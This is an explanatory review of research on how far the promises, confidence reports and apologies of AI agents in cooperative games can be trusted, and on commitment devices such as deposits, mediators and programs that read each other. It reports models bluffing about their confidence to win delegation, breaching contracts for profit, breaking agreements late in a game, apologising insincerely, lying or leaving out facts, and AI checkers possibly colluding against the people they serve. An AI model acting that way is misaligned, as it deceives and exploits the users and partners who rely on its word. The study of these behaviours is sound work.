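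The researchers then had a language model play the AI and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. Its reports of low confidence were therefore much more informative than its reports of high confidence. If the two kinds of task are equally common, a report of high confidence raises the chance that a task is one the AI would probably complete from 50% to only 64%, while a report of low confidence cuts it to 4%.

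Where the theory predicts constant bluffing, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report. Its average estimate was 68%, when in fact she always would. The model nearly always chose the report it estimated would earn it more, so a model that predicted the user's choices more accurately might bluff more often.

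The pattern continued when the model judged its own ability on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. When it reported confidence of at least 90%, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

Arghal and colleagues calculated that, with the bluffing in the first experiment, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. If she knew exactly how often the model bluffs, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports are no longer a reliable guide to which tasks are easy and which are hard. The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule, so real people might lose more or less.

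### Whether people learn from an AI's conduct

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) gave people plenty of time to learn. Its 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, without messages, against either another person or S++, the program on which S# was built. About half of each group was told falsely whether their partner was a person or a bot.

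Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with another person. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, and the gap lasted throughout the game. In a further test, the researchers told 190 people that data suggested they would do better to treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*) that "no matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice".

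The label made no detectable difference in the first round, but in the next two, people cooperated less with a partner labelled as a bot, even after identical moves. Rounds after that are harder to interpret because S++ adapts to its partner. As people defected more on labelled bots, those bots lowered their aspirations and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People may therefore have kept cooperating less partly because the labelled bots had a worse record.

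People learned to prefer bots in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). In each round, a participant called the selector had 10 points and faced two candidates. The candidates were people or bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The selector could ask each candidate a question, then either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned as much as it wanted. The same three players never met twice.

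The bots returned about 19 points on average and people about 11 or 12. When the researchers hid which candidates were bots, selectors chose bots and people about equally often. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as people's, but selectors did not learn to associate longer messages with higher returns. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to people. In the last round of the first experiment, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but those candidates returned 9.7.

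When the screen labelled the bots, selectors who invested chose a person 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five. By the tenth and final round, they expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a person. They still underestimated the bots by 1.8 points, but labels reduced their average loss through poor choices from 3.9 points a round to 2.7. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer version of the work with 975 participants, also found that labelled bots started at a disadvantage and gradually overtook people.

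Several differences between the experiments could explain why the label held back cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but helped people learn in the partner-selection experiment. Selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they rejected, so even someone who avoided bots could see how generous the bots were. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person who defected on the bot might never discover how it would have responded to steady cooperation. The GPT-4o bots also did not adapt to how people treated them, so their behavior was easier to learn than S++'s.

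The two games also create different incentives for someone who trusts the bot. A selector who expects a bot to return more has a simple reason to choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who expects the bot to cooperate may still be tempted to exploit it. Cooperating with S++ tended to earn people more over 50 rounds, but they had to discover this while the bot was also changing its behaviour. Participants' attitudes may also have differed, since the experiments took place years apart and recruited from different online platforms.

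### Whose record is it?

Selectors who learned that bots were generous could apply the lesson to bots they had never met, because every bot ran on GPT-4o with similar instructions. If a bot had run on another model, or had been told to keep as much as possible, the label "bot" would have misled them.

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps separated the identity that carries a reputation from the entity behind it. A company's name can therefore keep its reputation even as its owners change, and the owners have a reason to protect a name that customers value. An AI developer has the same reason when it replaces the model behind a familiar assistant, but that doesn't guarantee the new model will keep its word.

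An AI's past record is less informative after an update. Suppose an AI has kept 95% of its promises, and there is a 20% chance that an update has changed its behaviour. If it has changed, the person doesn't know what to expect and gives it a 50% chance of keeping a promise. The overall chance that it keeps its next promise is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%. Even a perfect record with the old version would raise this forecast only to 90%, so a few tests of the new version may be more useful than a longer history of the old one.

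New instructions can change an AI's behavior as much as a new model can, as the fair, cooperative and selfish agents built on GPT-4 showed. Someone whose own assistant has always been reliable therefore has little evidence of how the same model will behave when it bargains for a stranger, whose instructions they can't see.

A person may remember being betrayed by an AI that starts the next conversation with no memory of it. An AI without memory can't carry out a plan to build trust in one conversation and exploit it in another. But it could still keep its promises when little is at stake and break them whenever its input mentions a large sum, which would leave the person with the same misleading record as in the ten-game example.

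AI systems have one advantage over human strangers. If thousands of people use the same version under the same instructions, they can combine their experience, so a new user can learn from promises the AI made to others. A useful record has to include the version, the instructions and the stakes as well as the share of promises kept.

### What follows an apology

After a breach, an AI can apologise and promise to do better. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested what language models do next. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. Each then saw the other's message and chose whether to cooperate. The first experiment covered 8,160 such pairs.

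The table shows how often the models cooperated after an apology from an agent that had defected, as a percentage:

| Model | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its partner | Apologiser, after both defected | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

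GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected and then nearly always cooperated. Their apologies were reliable but, like GPT-5.2's promises, too common to change a well-informed listener's forecast much. Claude's apologies were more informative. After defecting alone, it cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. Mistral's apologies could be a bad sign. After both agents defected, it cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't.

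Mistral also apologised when its partner was at fault. In the trials without information about earlier rounds, it apologised all 30 times after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Both agents then defected in all 30.

In some apologies, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing option A, although A meant defecting. An agent that then chose A did what it had announced but broke what sounded like a promise to cooperate. Such failures may come from confusion about the game, which more pressure to be honest would not fix. The models were also apologising for earlier moves that the researchers had chosen for them.

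### Paying to be believed

An apology that costs something may be more convincing. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who found that people considered costlier apologies more sincere. But a payment is not good evidence if an agent that planned to defect again would also make it.

In one version of the game, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, and a player who defected on a cooperator received none. Suppose both will defect unless an apology works, and apologizing adds penalty points to the apologizer's total. An agent that plans to cheat once more avoids up to 6 points by persuading its partner to cooperate, so it would gain from any apology that added fewer than that. An agent that wants lasting cooperation avoids 4 points a round, or 20 over five rounds. An apology that added 7 points would therefore make sense only for the agent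 that wants lasting cooperation.

In a second experiment, agents could take on some of their partner's penalty points when they apologised. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the apologising agent had defected alone:

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
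| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

The average payments were all small enough for a cheater to afford, and they were not a consistent sign of cooperation. Both Claude agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 trials with a payment and in 9 of the 16 without one.

Payment may have mattered more to Gemini's partners. Gemini cooperated in all 22 trials in which it apologised without paying, but its partner defected in 18 of them. When Gemini paid, its partner always cooperated. The agents chose whether to pay, so differences in their messages or the payoffs might explain part of this. Still, an agent that intends to cooperate may need to offer more than words to a partner it has just exploited.

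All the recipients in these experiments were copies of the apologising model, and people may respond differently. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song (2021), in which how well an AI agent restored trust depended on how it presented the apology and whom it blamed for the failure. They also cite research showing that language models often apologise superficially, or reverse what they said, to satisfy a user who complains. A person who accepts such an apology may be trusting an AI that will make the same mistake again.

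A human who apologises may remember the episode and act differently next time, but an AI whose model, instructions and memory are unchanged has no obvious reason to behave differently in the same situation. Its renewed promise is easier to believe if something specific has changed, such as a corrected instruction or a saved record of the commitment, and if the AI then keeps its word when it next has a similar reason to break it.

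## What arrangements can make an AI's promise binding or checkable?

An AI with a good record can still break its next promise. A commitment device prevents the AI from breaking the promise or penalizes it for doing so, so the partner can rely on the device instead of judging the AI. Other arrangements leave the AI free to act but let the partner check something first, such as the rule the AI will follow.

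### Deposits and penalties

Suppose an AI promises to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and gives the platform running the game a deposit of *f* points, which it loses if it defects. With the payoffs from the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, the AI's earnings become:

| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps its promise** | 30 | 0 |
| **AI breaks its promise** | 37 − *f* | 17 − *f* |

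If the AI expects the person to cooperate, a deposit of 7 points is enough to make keeping the promise at least as profitable as breaking it. If it expects the person to defect, the deposit has to be 17. In general, if the AI thinks the person will cooperate with probability *p*, it does at least as well by keeping the promise when 30*p* ≥ 17 + 20*p* − *f*, or *p* ≥ (17 − *f*) / 10, where *f* is the deposit. A deposit of 12 is therefore enough if the AI thinks the person is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

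The AI's deposit doesn't change the person's incentives, since defecting on an AI that cooperates still gains them 7 points. The students who broke their agreements with cooperative agents already found those agents trustworthy, so a deposit from the AI alone might not have changed their behaviour. If both players deposit 10 points, the game becomes a stag hunt in which each should cooperate if the other is more than 70% likely to cooperate. If both deposit 17 points, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other does.

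If the AI's 17-point forfeit goes to the partner it cheated, a person who cooperates while the AI defects gets 17 points, the same as if both had defected. The forfeit then also compensates the person when the AI breaks its promise through incompetence, which no penalty would deter. The platform must also detect the breach. If it catches only one in four, the forfeits have to be four times as large, or 28 and 68 points.

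A language model has no money of its own, so its user or developer has to pay the deposit. The risk of losing it can affect the model's choice only if the model gives weight to the payer's money. Otherwise the deposit works more slowly, by giving the payer a reason to change the model or its instructions. Penalties on the agent itself are even weaker. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. A deposit paid in advance remains in place after the agent is shut down.

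The owner may also profit from the broken promise. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models as the customer or the supplier in a simulated catering contract. Payments and deliveries alternated over 11 weeks, and nobody enforced the terms. The partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role, and they did so about as often when the terms were easy to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived.

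In one game, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped because it reasoned that losing the payments was cheaper than doing the work. The money it was still owed had worked like a deposit until it became too small. Telling models not to breach first, or that the partners would deal with each other again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%. These measures often also cut the models' earnings substantially, and Sajja and colleagues warn that owners may encourage breaches for the extra profit.

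A third party can prevent some of these breaches by holding the money. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes that both sides sign a formal contract. A gate, run by an operator they both trust, then checks each of the agent's actions against the contract before allowing it. The operator can hold the payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client again. Under this system, a customer like GPT-5.6 Sol could not have kept the last payment. However, the gate enforces only what the contract contains, and translating what two people want into formal terms is difficult.

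### Agreements that other players enforce

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* compares binding and non-binding agreements in Diplomacy, the board game Cicero played. Kramár and colleagues gave game-playing programs a simple way to agree on contracts for the coming turn. Depending on the version, two players could agree not to attack each other or agree on every order both would give. When the rules made these contracts binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't.

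The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. The more sophisticated type searched for its most profitable move on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement. It won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements.

Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. Some programs stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game trying to widen the gap between their own chance of winning and the deviator's. For example, a sanctioning agent would choose a move that gave it an 18% chance of winning and the deviator 5% over a move that gave it 20% and the deviator 15%. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

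Kramár and colleagues next built a deviator that kept its contracts until breaking one would gain it a lot and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned the thresholds for both conditions over many games against six sanctioning agents. The tuned deviator kept 99.7 to 99.8% of its contracts. In games where it broke one, it did so on average around turn 82 of 101 in one version and turn 93 of 110 in the other. It won only 1 to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

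Sanctions therefore made nearly all the agreements reliable, but the deviator broke the rest when its partners could do least about it. They could not have foreseen this from a follow-through rate of 99.8%. The deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with one in seven for an average player, although it may often have been ahead already.

Sanctioning also burdens the agents that do it, and the burden grows with the number of deviators. The researchers found that a group of sanctioning agents was not completely stable, because its members could gain a little by breaking contracts themselves or by leaving the punishment to others. A person playing alone against one AI has no group to share this burden.

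### Mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* compares several ways to sustain cooperation among language models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates:

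| Arrangement | How it works | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and players see records of earlier play | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, by a rule they all know | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

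A mediator can make trust in the other player unnecessary. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both let it choose, and defect for the one who uses it if the other doesn't. If the AI uses the mediator, the person earns 30 points by using it too and at most 17 by choosing for themselves. If the AI doesn't, the person earns the same by using the mediator as by defecting. So for either player, using the mediator is never worse than defecting, whatever the other does.

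The models had to design the mediators and contracts and then vote on them. Between 80 and 89% of the mediators they proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game gave every player a reason to use the mediator if the others did. They did worse at designing contracts for the trust game, where all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 50 to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen. This partly explains why contracts did better than mediation, though the two results are too close to be sure of their order.

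Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation among selfish players. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so none of these arrangements guarantees cooperation. Reputation did worst even though the models could see how their partners had behaved, and giving them more information about those partners' earlier partners did not help. When better-scoring models gradually replaced the others in a simulation, earnings under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to at least 99%.

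The researchers left cheap talk out of the comparison because in theory it can't resolve these dilemmas. *When Agents Lie* points out that the benchmark measures whether players cooperate, not whether they do what they announced. Once both players have let a mediator move for them, neither can break a promise about its move. Good behaviour under such an arrangement is therefore weak evidence of what the same AI would do without it.

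Someone also has to decide what the players agreed. Wyse and colleagues tested ways of doing this in a board game in which two models needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, a judge model turned their agreement into a list of transfers, which the game carried out automatically. A player who had promised a chip and no longer had it scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation each turn to decide whether it covered the next move. Contracts that the models negotiated could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that real agreements are harder to enforce, because they rarely cover every case and going to court is expensive.

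Binding commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave people unable to reverse high-stakes decisions. GPT-5.2 sometimes threatened to defect for the rest of the game if the person ever defected. A device that forced it to carry out that threat would have ended cooperation permanently after one defection, even if the person had pressed the wrong button and apologised.

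### Programs that read each other

An AI could also reveal the rule it will use to choose. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Call this program the copy-checker. The table compares it with two simpler programs, using the same payoffs as before and listing the person's points first:

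| | AI submits copy-checker | AI submits "always cooperate" | AI submits "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person submits copy-checker** | 30, 30 | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |
| **Person submits "always cooperate"** | 0, 37 | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Person submits "always defect"** | 17, 17 | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the AI has submitted the copy-checker, the person earns 30 points by submitting it too. Any other program makes the AI's program defect and earns the person 17 points at most. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so two copy-checkers form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they meet only once, because each program responds to the other player's choice of program before either makes a move. Two players who both submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

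The copy-checker cooperates only with what Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls "an exact copy of this program", so one extra space in the text would make it defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a program that avoids this problem by looking for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a set length and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two such programs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each has to prove what the other will do before it can decide.

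A person facing a language model can't use this method directly. Companies often keep their models' parameters secret, and publishing them would not be enough, because the parameters are billions of numbers and a reader can't tell from looking at them when the model will cooperate. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Many models also choose partly at random, so the same parameters and input can lead to different moves.

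The AI can't read the person's program either, because the person doesn't have one. If the AI alone committed to a visible rule, such as "always cooperate", the person could defect and collect 37 points. Program equilibrium depends on each side's rule responding to the other's.

Reading the AI's written instructions would be easier, but they don't determine its moves. Given the same description of a fair player, the GPT-4 and Claude agents broke agreements at very different rates.

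A more practical option is for the model to write a short program that plays for it. The person could read the program, or ask another model to, and submit one of their own. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand such programs. They showed each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code. Models made more mistakes with programs that chose partly at random.

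An error rate of one in eight is high for someone deciding whether to rely on a program, especially if its author wants to mislead them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs and revise them after seeing their opponent's earlier code. Only agents instructed to deceive wrote programs that used feints, although they did not score much better than their opponents. Anyone relying on a program also needs to know that the one they read is the one that will play, since its owner could change it after they inspect it.

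A person who can't see how a model works may still learn something about it by questioning it or playing practice games with it. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to players who have only partial information about each other's programs. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and also increased cooperation in populations of programs that adapted over time. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude against the people relying on them.

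### Checking part of what an AI says

An AI's message may mix claims that the listener can check with claims that they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied such messages in a game between two language models. The sender had 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a job applicant or a used car, and its goal was to give the receiver a favourable impression. Half of the facts were checkable, but the receiver lost points for each check and could make only a limited number. The sender was penalised if a check exposed a false claim.

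The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, the sender lied and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's judgments of the facts were least accurate. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's judgments were most accurate in that version.

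Checking can lose a receiver more points than it gains. GPT-4.1 mini was nearly as accurate a receiver as the other models, but in the 12-fact version it lost so many points to checks that its average score was below zero. Lying gained senders fairly little. As a sender, GPT-4.1 mini made almost no false claims, though it left out more than half of the information, weighted by importance. Its average score was 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the most successful senders, on a scale from −1 to 1.

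These claims were about existing facts, but "I will cooperate" is about the future, so nobody can check it in the same way. A partner can, however, check whether the conditions for keeping the promise are in place. If an assistant says it will send a reminder tomorrow, the user can look for the scheduled task. If an agent says it has put up a deposit, the platform can confirm the amount. The experiment suggests that the person should also ask about anything the AI leaves out. For example, an agent could truthfully mention its deposit but leave out that it would gain more than the deposit by breaking its promise.

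### Which arrangements people have tried

Almost all of this evidence comes from AI systems playing against other AI systems or programs. There were no human players in the tests of Diplomacy contracts, the mediators and payments in *CoopEval*, the programs that read each other or the mixed messages. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people could chat freely with GPT-5.2, but they had no deposits, binding contracts or access to its decision rule. In that experiment and in the games with S#, the arrangement people faced was punishment by the other player in later rounds.

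People may respond to the untested arrangements differently than language models do. A model told to maximise its points has a clear reason to accept a well-designed contract, but a person may misunderstand the terms, distrust the enforcer or resent having to put up a deposit. An experiment could compare games in which only the AI puts up 17 points with games in which both players do. If people cooperate much more when only the AI puts up a deposit, doubt about its promise was probably holding them back. If they cooperate more only when they also have a deposit to lose, the temptation to exploit the AI was more likely the reason.
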